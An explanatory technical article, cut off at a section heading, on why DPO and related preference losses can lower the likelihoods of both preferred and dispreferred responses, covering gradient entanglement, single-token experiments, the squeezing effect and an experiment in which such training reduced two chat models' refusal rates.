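# Preference losses that separate the updates to preferred and dispreferred responses

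## What is preference training, and how can both likelihoods fall?

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another model judge which is better, and adjust the model to favour that answer. The best-known method that works directly on such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO and most of its relatives train the model to widen the gap between the likelihoods of the two answers, and the gap can widen even while both likelihoods fall. The model then becomes less likely to give the answer its developers wanted, and the lost probability goes to other answers that nobody chose.

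DPO is still in use. The technical reports on two families of open models, *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Ministral 3* (2026), both describe a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning. Ministral generates new pairs of responses during training, and a reward model ranks the responses in each pair.

### Likelihoods, fine-tuning and pairs

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a response, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is usually very small, so practitioners take its natural logarithm, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. This sum is called the log-likelihood of the response and is written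 log π(y|x), where π is the model. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the response is more likely. For example, a response of 40 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-likelihood of about −40.

After initial training on a large amount of text, language models go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-likelihood of those responses. SFT contains no examples of what to avoid, so it can also raise the log-likelihood of bad responses. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on correct solutions to school mathematics problems and found that the log-likelihood of incorrect solutions rose too, ending close to that of the correct ones.

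Each preference pair contrasts a preferred response y+ with a dispreferred response y− to the same prompt x. Olmo 3's DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies the model's training stages. A preferred response need not be good. The Olmo team paired responses that were no longer useful for SFT with worse ones, on the theory that the training signal comes from the difference in quality.

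The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model to score responses as the judges would, then train the language model to get high scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from a reference model, π_ref. DPO keeps the reference model but doesn't use a separate reward model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes the reference model as a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which the DPO stage begins.

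### The DPO loss

DPO measures each response against the reference model by a log-ratio:

u+ = log π(y+|x) − log π_ref(y+|x)

u− = log π(y−|x) − log π_ref(y−|x)

Both log-ratios are zero when training starts, because the model and its frozen copy are still identical. A log-ratio of −5 means that the response has become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than it was at the start.

The margin is the log-likelihood of y+ minus that of y−. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other, u+ − u−, gives the margin under the trained model minus the margin under the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

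L = −log σ(β(u+ − u−)),

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Here σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. DPO treats β times the log-ratio as the reward of a response and, following a standard model of choice named after Bradley and Terry, reads the sigmoid of the difference in rewards as the probability that a judge would prefer y+. The loss is small when that probability is high. At the start it is −log 0.5, or 0.693, for every pair.

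The positive constant β comes from the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. In the preference loss, it determines how large a gain in margin is needed to bring the loss close to zero. With β = 0.1, a gain of 13 reduces the loss to 0.241. With β = 0.5, the same gain reduces it to about 0.0015, and the pair has almost no further influence on training.

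The derivation explains why only a difference appears in the formula. For a reward r and a penalty of strength β, the best possible model in the RLHF problem has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so it can't be computed in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for y+ and y− and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so DPO never has to compute it. The loss then depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so subtracting 5 from both leaves it unchanged.

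The formula guarantees only that the likelihood of preferred responses rises relative to that of dispreferred ones. Rafailov and colleagues described an update as raising the first likelihood and lowering the second, which is the natural reading of the formula.

### A margin that grows while both likelihoods fall

Suppose that before training the preferred response has a log-likelihood of −40 and the dispreferred one −42, and that after some training these have fallen to −45 and −60. The margin between them has grown from 2 to 15. The log-ratios are −5 and −18, a difference of 13. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has therefore fallen from 0.693 to about 0.241, even though the preferred response has become about 148 times less likely.

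Two other outcomes with exactly the same loss show how little the number reveals.

| | log-likelihood of y+ | log-likelihood of y− | Margin | Loss | Change in y+ | Change in y− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.693 | none | none |
| Both fall | −45 | −60 | 15 | 0.241 | 148 times less likely | 66 million times less likely |
| They separate | −35 | −50 | 15 | 0.241 | 148 times more likely | 3,000 times less likely |
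| Both rise | −25 | −40 | 15 | 0.241 | 3.3 million times more likely | 7 times more likely |

The factors look large because small changes per token multiply over a whole response. If y+ has 40 tokens, a fall in its log-likelihood from −40 to −45 lowers the typical token's probability only from 0.37 to 0.32. But the loss does not stop the fall there. At a loss of 0.241, the pair still pushes the model towards a wider margin with a little under half the initial strength, whatever the two likelihoods are. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the probability of y− is close to zero and the loss is at its lowest whatever the probability of y+.

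Measured runs look much like the second row. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements on an AI assistant's replies. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-likelihood fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the dispreferred ones, so the margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Normal training runs make far fewer passes, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to practice. The direction is more useful, and it was already clear at the hundredth pass, when the preferred responses averaged −280.5.

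### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave this phenomenon its usual name, likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses in the training set. The same definition applies to a single pair. If the loss and the log-likelihood of y+ both fall, the log-likelihood of y− must have fallen by more.

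The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability that y+ and y− lose goes to other responses. This amount is negligible by itself, since e^(−40) is about four billionths of a billionth. But all responses share the same model parameters, so an update that lowers the probabilities of y+ and y− also shifts those of many similar responses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as y+, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

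They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, where the probabilities are large enough to observe directly. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, but the tokens that gained most were "yes" in lower case and variants with a leading space, so the change would not matter to users. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a larger experiment, the same team found that training meant to reinforce a model's refusals of unsafe requests made it refuse them less often.

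Whether a fall in the preferred response's likelihood is harmful also depends on the task. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024), which introduced the Eurus family of reasoning models, argues that it is no great problem in open conversation, where a prompt has many valid answers. In mathematics and programming, correct answers are few and wrong ones plentiful, so probability lost by a correct answer is more likely to go to a wrong one. The quality of y+ matters too. A fall is undesirable if y+ came from a strong model or a human expert, but welcome if y+ was only the better of two poor drafts and the probability moves to a better response.

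Both likelihoods can also rise, as in the last row of the table, though this case gets less attention. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Both log-likelihoods rose in some runs and fell in others, and the margin grew either way. A joint rise is harmless when y− is only a duller summary, but not when y− is an unsafe answer that training is meant to make rarer. Someone who tracks only the margin can miss that the unsafe answer has become more common. The paper attributes both patterns to what it calls gradient entanglement, in which the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other response's gradient.

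### The reports of 2024

In 2024, several groups found within a few months of each other that both likelihoods can fall during training; Razin and colleagues cite six papers from that year. Pang and colleagues saw the likelihood of correct solutions decline under plain DPO, especially after SFT on those same solutions. The Eurus team saw the rewards of both responses fall throughout DPO training. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score dropped from 46.5 to 44.5, and the 70-billion-parameter run failed as the rewards fell toward minus infinity.

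Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that the fall is common but not universal. Both log-likelihoods fell when they trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, where both responses in each pair came from the same model. When they trained the larger Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where the responses came from models of differing ability, the log-likelihood of the preferred response rose and that of the dispreferred one fell, as intended.

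An early paper, *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), argued that some decline should be expected. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the trained model. That divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so the average log-ratio starts at zero and falls once they differ. If SFT has already fitted the reference model to the preferred responses, the likelihood of those responses must therefore fall on average. The algebra is right, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Tajwar and colleagues pointed out that likelihoods often fall even when the reference model does not match the preferred responses, and Razin and colleagues found displacement in base models that had not gone through SFT. Even a decline that is expected may be harmful.

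*DPO-Shift* (2025) later found that the average log-likelihoods of both responses also dropped on test data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, still describe the theoretical understanding of the problem as partial.

Most proposals to fix this problem change the loss or the training data. Some add a loss term that keeps the preferred response's likelihood from falling, or weaken the term that lowers the dispreferred response's likelihood. Others constrain the pair's combined probability so that it doesn't shrink, or use separate losses to give each response its own target. All of these designs are decoupled, in the sense that they give some separate control over the two likelihoods. The remaining option is to keep the training method and choose pairs on which the ordinary loss does little damage.

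## Why do the two likelihoods move together?

Both responses in a pair share the same model parameters, so a training step that changes the likelihood of one also changes the likelihood of the other. If the two responses are alike, raising one likelihood tends to raise the other, so the upward push on y+ and the downward push on y− work against each other. The stronger push can then move both likelihoods in its own direction. Yuan and colleagues described this effect, gradient entanglement, and derived the conditions under which it occurs.

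### One training step

The gradient of a response's log-likelihood is a vector that gives, for each model parameter, the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as that parameter increases. A small step along the gradient raises the log-likelihood, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. Let g+ be the gradient for y+ and g− the gradient for y−.

A preference loss combines the two. One step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

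η(a+ g+ − a− g−).

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The update weights a+ and a− come from the loss. In DPO they are always equal, because the loss depends only on the difference u+ − u−, and raising u+ changes that difference exactly as much as lowering u− does. Differentiating the loss gives

a+ = a− = β σ(−β(u+ − u−)).

This is β/2 at the start of training, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

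The effect on each log-likelihood is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. To compute the inner product ⟨v, w⟩ of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add up the results. It is positive if the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, ‖v‖². For a small step, then:

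change in log π(y+|x) ≈ η(a+‖g+‖² − a−⟨g+, g−⟩)

change in log π(y−|x) ≈ η(a+⟨g+, g−⟩ − a−‖g−‖²)

In the first line, the term a+‖g+‖² raises the likelihood of y+ as intended, and the other term is a side effect of pushing y− down. In the second line, −a−‖g−‖² lowers the likelihood of y− as intended, and the other term is a side effect of pushing y+ up. Both side effects depend on the inner product of g+ and g−. If it were zero, each likelihood would respond only to its own gradient.

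The second line also explains why supervised fine-tuning made incorrect solutions more likely in the experiment by Pang and colleagues. Fine-tuning on y+ alone is equivalent to setting a− to zero, so the log-likelihood of y− changes by ηa+⟨g+, g−⟩, which is an increase if the inner product is positive.

### The three cases for DPO

Here a is DPO's common weight. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, ηa‖g+ − g−‖². A squared length is never negative, so a small enough step never shrinks the margin of the pair it trains on. Whether each likelihood rises or falls depends on how the inner product of g+ and g− compares with ‖g+‖² and ‖g−‖².

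| Inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ | y+ | y− |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g+‖² and ‖g−‖² | rises | falls |
| Above ‖g+‖² but below ‖g−‖² | falls | falls by more |
| Above ‖g−‖² but below ‖g+‖² | rises by more | rises |

There is no fourth case. An inner product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, so it can't exceed both squares.

Suppose g+ has length 2, g− has length 3 and their inner product is 4.8. In units of ηa, the log-likelihood of y+ changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and that of y− by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2. Both fall, and the margin grows by 3.4. If the lengths were swapped, the log-likelihood of y+ would rise by 4.2 and that of y− by 0.8, and the margin would still grow by 3.4. With the original lengths but an inner product of 3, the log-likelihood of y+ would rise by 1 and that of y− would fall by 6, as intended.

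Both likelihoods therefore fall only if the gradients point in similar directions and g− is longer than g+. The preferred response's likelihood falls when the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is their inner product divided by both lengths, exceeds ‖g+‖/‖g−‖. In the example, the cosine is 0.8 and the ratio is 2/3, so it falls. If the gradients were equally long, the cosine would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Yuan and colleagues found that g− was often longer in practice, which is consistent with joint falls being reported more often than joint rises.

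Losses with unequal weights have different thresholds, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives the range of a+/a− in which the two likelihoods separate.

The same calculation applies to any third response z. If g_z is the gradient of its log-likelihood, that log-likelihood changes by ηa⟨g_z, g+ − g−⟩, so it rises when g_z has a larger inner product with g+ than with g−. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) writes these changes in terms of probability, which multiplies each one by the response's current probability, so if two responses have the same rise in log-likelihood, the one that was already more likely gains more probability.

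### Tokens that both responses share

The log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum of token gradients. The inner product ⟨g+, g−⟩ is therefore the sum of the inner products between every token gradient in y+ and every token gradient in y−. Pairs of tokens in similar contexts tend to contribute negatively if the tokens contrast and positively if they are the same, and two answers to the same prompt usually share many tokens.

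Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs of responses that differ in a single token in the middle. Before that token the two responses are identical, so the upward and downward updates cancel. At the differing token, training has the intended effect. After it, the responses contain the same tokens, but these follow different text, so the model gives them different probabilities in y+ and y−.

The direction of the change at these later tokens follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. If a token has probability p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, so an update changes the score of an unlikely token more than that of a likely one. For example, if "Positive sentiment" is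 the preferred response, the word "sentiment" might have probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The preferred response then raises the word's score by 0.1 times the step size, and the dispreferred response lowers it by 0.4 times the step size. If we assume for simplicity that both contexts share the same scores, the word's score falls by 0.3 times the step size, and the word becomes less likely in both responses.

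This result requires the shared ending to be more predictable after the preferred token than after the dispreferred one. If it were less predictable, its log-probability in the preferred response would rise. The effect is small for each token. If all the remaining probability is on one other token, the log-probability of "sentiment" in the preferred response falls by 0.06 in these units, while that of the differing token rises by about 1. It would take around 17 such tokens to cancel the gain. A long shared ending can therefore lower the log-probability of the whole preferred response, but a short one should not.

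To test the theory, the same team trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the correct label and the dispreferred one the opposite label. In one dataset each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". A second dataset added a short suffix ("Positive sentiment"), and a third a longer one ("Positive sentiment based on my judgement"). After supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the preferred response became more likely only in the single-word data. Its likelihood fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one.

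The gradients matched this pattern. The cosine between the two responses' gradients soon became negative in the single-word data, but it was positive when the responses had a suffix and higher when the suffix was longer. In a fourth dataset, where the responses also shared an opening, the researchers compared the gradients of individual tokens. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the cosines for identical tokens were much higher, some close to 1.

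The test supports the predicted ordering but not the exact threshold. In the suffix datasets, the inner product never exceeded ‖g+‖², so the formula predicts that the likelihood of y+ should rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose. The formula also describes plain gradient descent on one pair, whereas a real run updates the model on batches of pairs, usually with an optimizer that rescales the gradient. The formula is better for explaining why the likelihoods move together than for predicting what will happen in a particular run.

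*GAW-PO* (2026) uses the token-level inner products to protect dispreferred tokens whose gradients align with preferred responses. It compares each token with its own pair and with an average over all preferred responses in the dataset, since a token in one pair's dispreferred response may be useful in another pair's preferred response. Replacing the single average with four cluster averages raised the mean benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94, so it is unclear whether the finer comparison matters.

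Shared wording is also only part of the explanation. Razin and colleagues found that the edit distance between two responses, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, did not predict which pairs in ordinary preference datasets caused the preferred response's probability to fall. They also showed that this probability can fall even when the two responses share no tokens.

### Pairs of single tokens

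The prompts in the single-token experiments ask whether the model would make a certain statement, and the answers include "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Never". After brief supervised fine-tuning, each run applied 100 steps of DPO to a single prompt. Because each answer is one token and each run uses one prompt, there are no shared suffixes or other training examples to interfere.

The preferred token still lost probability in every setting. The table gives the largest drop between any two points in a run, averaged over runs.

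| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

These drops start partway through training. Llama's "Yes" gained 0.53 in probability in the first five steps, then later lost almost all its probability. By step 100, lowercase "yes" had gained 0.26 and the version with a leading space had gained 0.69. Gemma's "No" recovered from its dip and ended on average 0.84 above its starting probability.

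OLMo's shift from "No" to "Yes" was also temporary. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, a harmless substitute. Displacement would therefore have left the model more likely to give the opposite of the intended answer if training had stopped after five steps, but not by the end of the run.

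Without supervised fine-tuning, Llama's "Sure" fell further, from 0.99 to nearly zero. The problem is also not specific to DPO's sigmoid. IPO, a related loss that uses a squared error to target a fixed margin, lowered OLMo's "No" from 0.88 to 0.01 with "Never" as the alternative. It lowered Llama's "Yes" only from 0.99 to 0.95.

### The geometry of the last layer

To explain these results, Razin and colleagues looked at how a model scores tokens. Most of the network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden state. The last layer holds an unembedding vector W_z for each token z in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩.

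DPO trains the model to increase the score of the preferred token relative to that of the dispreferred one. The quickest way to do this through the hidden state h is to move it in the direction W_+ − W_−, where W_+ and W_− are the unembeddings of the two tokens. But this also changes the score of every other token z, by an amount proportional to ⟨W_z, W_+ − W_−⟩, where W_z is the unembedding of z. If W_+ and W_− are similar, subtracting them removes most of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may be only weakly related to the preferred token.

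In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, "No" is (4, 2), "Never" is (6, 0) and "Yes" is (−4, 2), where the first coordinate represents negation. The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−2, 2), which points towards less negation. Moving h in that direction changes the score of "No" by −4, "Never" by −12 and "Yes" by +12, all times the step size. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, because its score falls less, but "Yes" gains far more.

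Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but directions in that space often correspond to aspects of meaning. In all the pairs in the table above, the part of W_+ − W_− perpendicular to W_+ was longer than the part parallel to it. That makes it easier for probability to move to a word unrelated to the preferred one or opposite in meaning.

In the general theorem, two quantities push the preferred token's likelihood down. One is ⟨W_+, W_−⟩, the similarity between the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The other is the average of ⟨W_z, W_+ − W_−⟩ over the remaining tokens z, weighted by their current probabilities. Other terms push the likelihood up, so it does not always fall when the preferred and dispreferred tokens are similar.

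### Why one theorem predicts no fall

Yuan and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to rule these results out. It covers one-token responses and assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, including both responses. The inner product of the two gradients is then −‖h‖²/M, and each gradient has squared length (M − 1)‖h‖²/M. Since the inner product is negative, the likelihood of y+ must rise and that of y− must fall.

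The theorem, however, assumes that the hidden state is frozen and only the last layer learns. Razin and colleagues proved a more general version under the same assumption, in which the log-likelihood of the preferred token changes at a rate proportional to (1 − π(y+|x) + π(y−|x))‖h‖², which can't be negative. When the probability is spread evenly, this reduces to ‖h‖², the first theorem's result. But real training usually changes the hidden state as well.

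The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose "No" starts with a probability of 0.6, "Never" with 0.1 and "Yes" with 0.3, and there are no other tokens. These probabilities fix the hidden state, whose squared length is about 0.97. The rates of change in log-likelihood are then:

| Token | From changing the last layer | From changing the hidden state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | +0.5 | −4.0 | −3.5 |
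| Never (dispreferred) | −1.5 | −12.0 | −13.5 |
| Yes | −0.5 | +12.0 | +11.5 |

If we train only the last layer, the probability of "No" rises and that of "Never" falls, which follows from the theorem. If the hidden state changes too, both fall and the probability shifts to "Yes". This joint fall is also a case of gradient entanglement, because the inner product of the gradients over both sets of parameters is about 8.6, between ‖g+‖² (5.1) and ‖g−‖² (22.1).

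For longer responses, the theory adds inner products between the hidden states of y+ and those of y−. Each inner product has a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets tested. The likelihoods of responses with similar hidden states therefore tend to fall together, and the CHES score measures this similarity to help choose training pairs. Training on a pair can also lower the likelihood of the preferred response to a different prompt, most obviously when that response is also the pair's dispreferred response.

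The analysis simplifies by treating every hidden state as a free parameter, whereas a real network computes all of them from shared weights. It also does not give a simple description of which long responses will gain probability, a question that Razin and colleagues leave open.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied the downward push by itself. Lowering the probability of one token must raise the probability of others, and most of the gain goes to tokens that were already likely. They called this the squeezing effect and used it to explain why long DPO training on responses from a source other than the model makes even the desired responses less likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, attributes this to improper use of gradient ascent, which raises the loss on a response instead of lowering it.

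The effect comes from the softmax. A step that pushes down a token with probability p lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and push down the last. With a step size of 1, their scores change by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about ten times as much probability as the last token loses. Most of that gain comes from the two middle tokens, which lose probability even though their scores rise. If the preferred response were the third token, it would lose about a third of its probability.

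This is why pushing down responses that are already unlikely does damage. They have almost no probability left to lose, but the push on their scores is close to its maximum. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, which should help, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that it often shrinks too little. The gradient from an "easy negative", a dispreferred response that already has low probability under the model, then stays disproportionately large. An average over the whole response can also hide the problem because, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, a response may contain a few very unlikely tokens even though its typical token is still fairly likely.

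Squeezing can't explain the single-token experiments, though, because DPO also pushes y+ up. If both pushes act on the same prediction with equal weight, their effects on the other tokens' scores cancel, so the score of y+ rises by 1, the score of y− falls by 1, and no other score changes. In the example, the third token's probability would then rise from 0.09 to about 0.21. Razin and colleagues raised this objection, and it holds whenever the hidden state is frozen and each response is one token long, which is the setting Ren and Sutherland had analysed.

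In longer responses, most tokens come after y+ and y− diverge. Training then raises the probabilities of y+'s tokens in one context and lowers those of y−'s tokens in another, so the upward push no longer cancels the squeezing. The objection therefore shows that likelihoods can fall together without squeezing, but squeezing may still contribute in ordinary training.

### The 3D-properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related account of how DPO changes during training: the likelihood of dispreferred responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing them, and the probability they lose spreads to responses outside the training data.

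They compare how sensitive the loss is to the two probabilities. The loss is π(y+|x)/π(y−|x) times as sensitive to π(y−|x) as it is to π(y+|x). If y+ has a probability of 0.3 and y− has a probability of 0.003, this ratio is 100. When β is below 1 and the probability of y− approaches zero, the sensitivity to π(y−|x) grows without limit, while the sensitivity to π(y+|x) approaches zero. They conclude that DPO loses its ability to steer the preferred response.

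But training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. The probability of y− therefore moves at a rate proportional to its current value, which exactly cancels the growing factor. DPO gives g+ and g− equal weights throughout training, however unlikely y− becomes. The same objection applies to the paper's claim that reward models avoid the problem because their two sensitivities are balanced, since DPO's sensitivities are also balanced when measured against log-likelihoods. Yuan and colleagues think that entanglement affects reward models as well, although a language model trained with a reward model learns from its own samples and not directly from the pairs.

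The two gradients still tend to differ in length. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as the tokens of y− become unlikely and 0 as those of y+ become likely. This tends to make g− longer than g+, which is one of the two conditions for both likelihoods to fall. Yan and colleagues' conclusion may therefore be roughly right, even though their calculation does not establish it.

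Their toy experiment shows the sequence they describe. They trained a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred responses became more likely at first and then declined, while probability moved to the two unseen responses. The decline was mild when the preferred and dispreferred responses each started with a probability of 0.12. The network saw the same few pairs hundreds of times, far more often than a language model usually would.

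The team also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with full marks rose from 32.2% to 37.1% when both responses in each pair came from the model itself, and dropped to 26.8% when both came from elsewhere. The likelihood of dispreferred responses fell most slowly when the model wrote both responses, as expected from the theory. The 33-billion-parameter model improved in both cases, from 44.5% to 47.5% with its own responses and to 46.6% with responses from elsewhere. Changing the source of the responses also changes their style and quality, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the falling likelihoods.

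A late phase in which the downward push dominates need not be harmful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effects of DPO's two pushes at different points in training. On prompts unlike the training data, the upward push at first moved the model towards its eventual behaviour while the downward push worked against it, and later the roles reversed. The study suggests that the downward push may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

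## Can falling likelihoods undo safety training?

Falling likelihoods did undo safety training in at least one experiment. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models on pairs meant to make them refuse unsafe requests, and both models ended up refusing far less often than before. The experiment is small, but it is the main evidence that displacement can be catastrophic outside the single-token runs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a reason to look for new training methods.

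### The refusal experiment

The two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, date from 2024. Both already refused most unsafe requests, so the experiment represents a further round of safety training on a fairly safe model. The prompts came from the base set of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 requests that a model should decline. The team dropped 15 that lacked the human-labelled responses needed for a later comparison and split the rest into 85% for training and 15% for testing, or about 370 and 65 prompts.

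Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, the reward model PairRM chose between them, though choosing at random led to similar results. Training was a single pass over each model's own pairs, with β = 0.1 and about a dozen updates of 32 pairs each.

Averaged over three runs, Gemma's refusal rate on the unsafe training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The average log-likelihood of the preferred responses also fell, by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama, which meets the usual definition of displacement.

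One training prompt asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. In both sampled responses, Llama declined in a single sentence and then offered, in identical words, to help with something else, but after training it wrote the email.

Safety training often costs a model some refusals because developers mix in other data that rewards helpful answers. There was no such data here.

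### Two refusals in one pair

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The reward model scored one refusal higher, and DPO then lowered the likelihood of the other. This resembles the single-token runs in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

The gradients suggest why, since the effect on any third response depends on g+ − g−. If y+ and y− are both refusals, their gradients share much of what makes refusals likely in general, and the subtraction cancels that shared part. The remainder mostly reflects a difference in wording, so it does little to make refusals more likely and may happen to favour a compliant answer. If y+ refuses and y− complies, the difference between refusing and complying remains, so other refusals tend to become more likely too.

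A model that refuses more often also produces more pairs of two refusals. If it refused independently with probability 0.8, 64% of its pairs would contain two refusals and 32% would contain one. At a probability of 0.95, the shares would be about 90% and 10%. Two responses to the same prompt usually agree more often than independent draws would, so mixed pairs are even rarer. Repeated rounds of training on a model's own responses could therefore run into the problem as the model becomes safer.

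Razin and colleagues also trained on each kind of same-label pair separately. Refusals fell when they used only pairs of refusals, as expected, but also when they used only pairs of non-refusals. The second result is harder to explain, because probability that leaves an unsafe answer could just as well go to a refusal. It may have gone to other unsafe answers that resemble the preferred one. The preferred response in these pairs was itself unsafe, so these pairs did not train the model to refuse.

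### The CHES score

To find the damaging pairs without training on them first, the team simplified its theory of longer responses. The coefficients on the inner products between hidden states lie between −2 and 2, and setting them all to one produces the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let S+ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of y+, and let S− be the same sum for y−. Then

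CHES(y+, y−) = ⟨S+, S−⟩ − ‖S+‖².

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses as more alike and that the likelihood of y+ is expected to fall more. If S+ is (3, 1) and S− is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If S− is (1, 4) instead, the score is 7 − 10 = −3.

The formula has the same form as the condition for a DPO step to lower the likelihood of y+, ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g+‖² > 0, with a sum of hidden states in place of each gradient. Computing the score therefore requires only one pass of the dataset through the model and no gradients. But the real coefficients aren't all equal to one, and the score leaves out the effect of the unembeddings, so we can't use its sign to determine whether the likelihood of y+ will fall, and the score is better suited to ranking pairs.

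The score also depends heavily on length. Suppose the hidden states of both responses have the same average, a vector of length one. If y+ has 100 tokens and y− has 200, the score is 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000. If we swap the token counts, it is 20,000 − 40,000 = −20,000. Real hidden states are somewhat like this. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses are positive. The highest-scoring pairs therefore tend to have a longer dispreferred response. One of Gemma's highest-scoring pairs has a preferred tutorial on braiding hair of 268 tokens and a dispreferred one of 564. One of Llama's lowest-scoring pairs has a preferred 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a dispreferred 16-token reply that contains no recipe.

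A length-normalised version replaces each sum with an average. In the invented example, it gives zero for both orders.

### Testing the score

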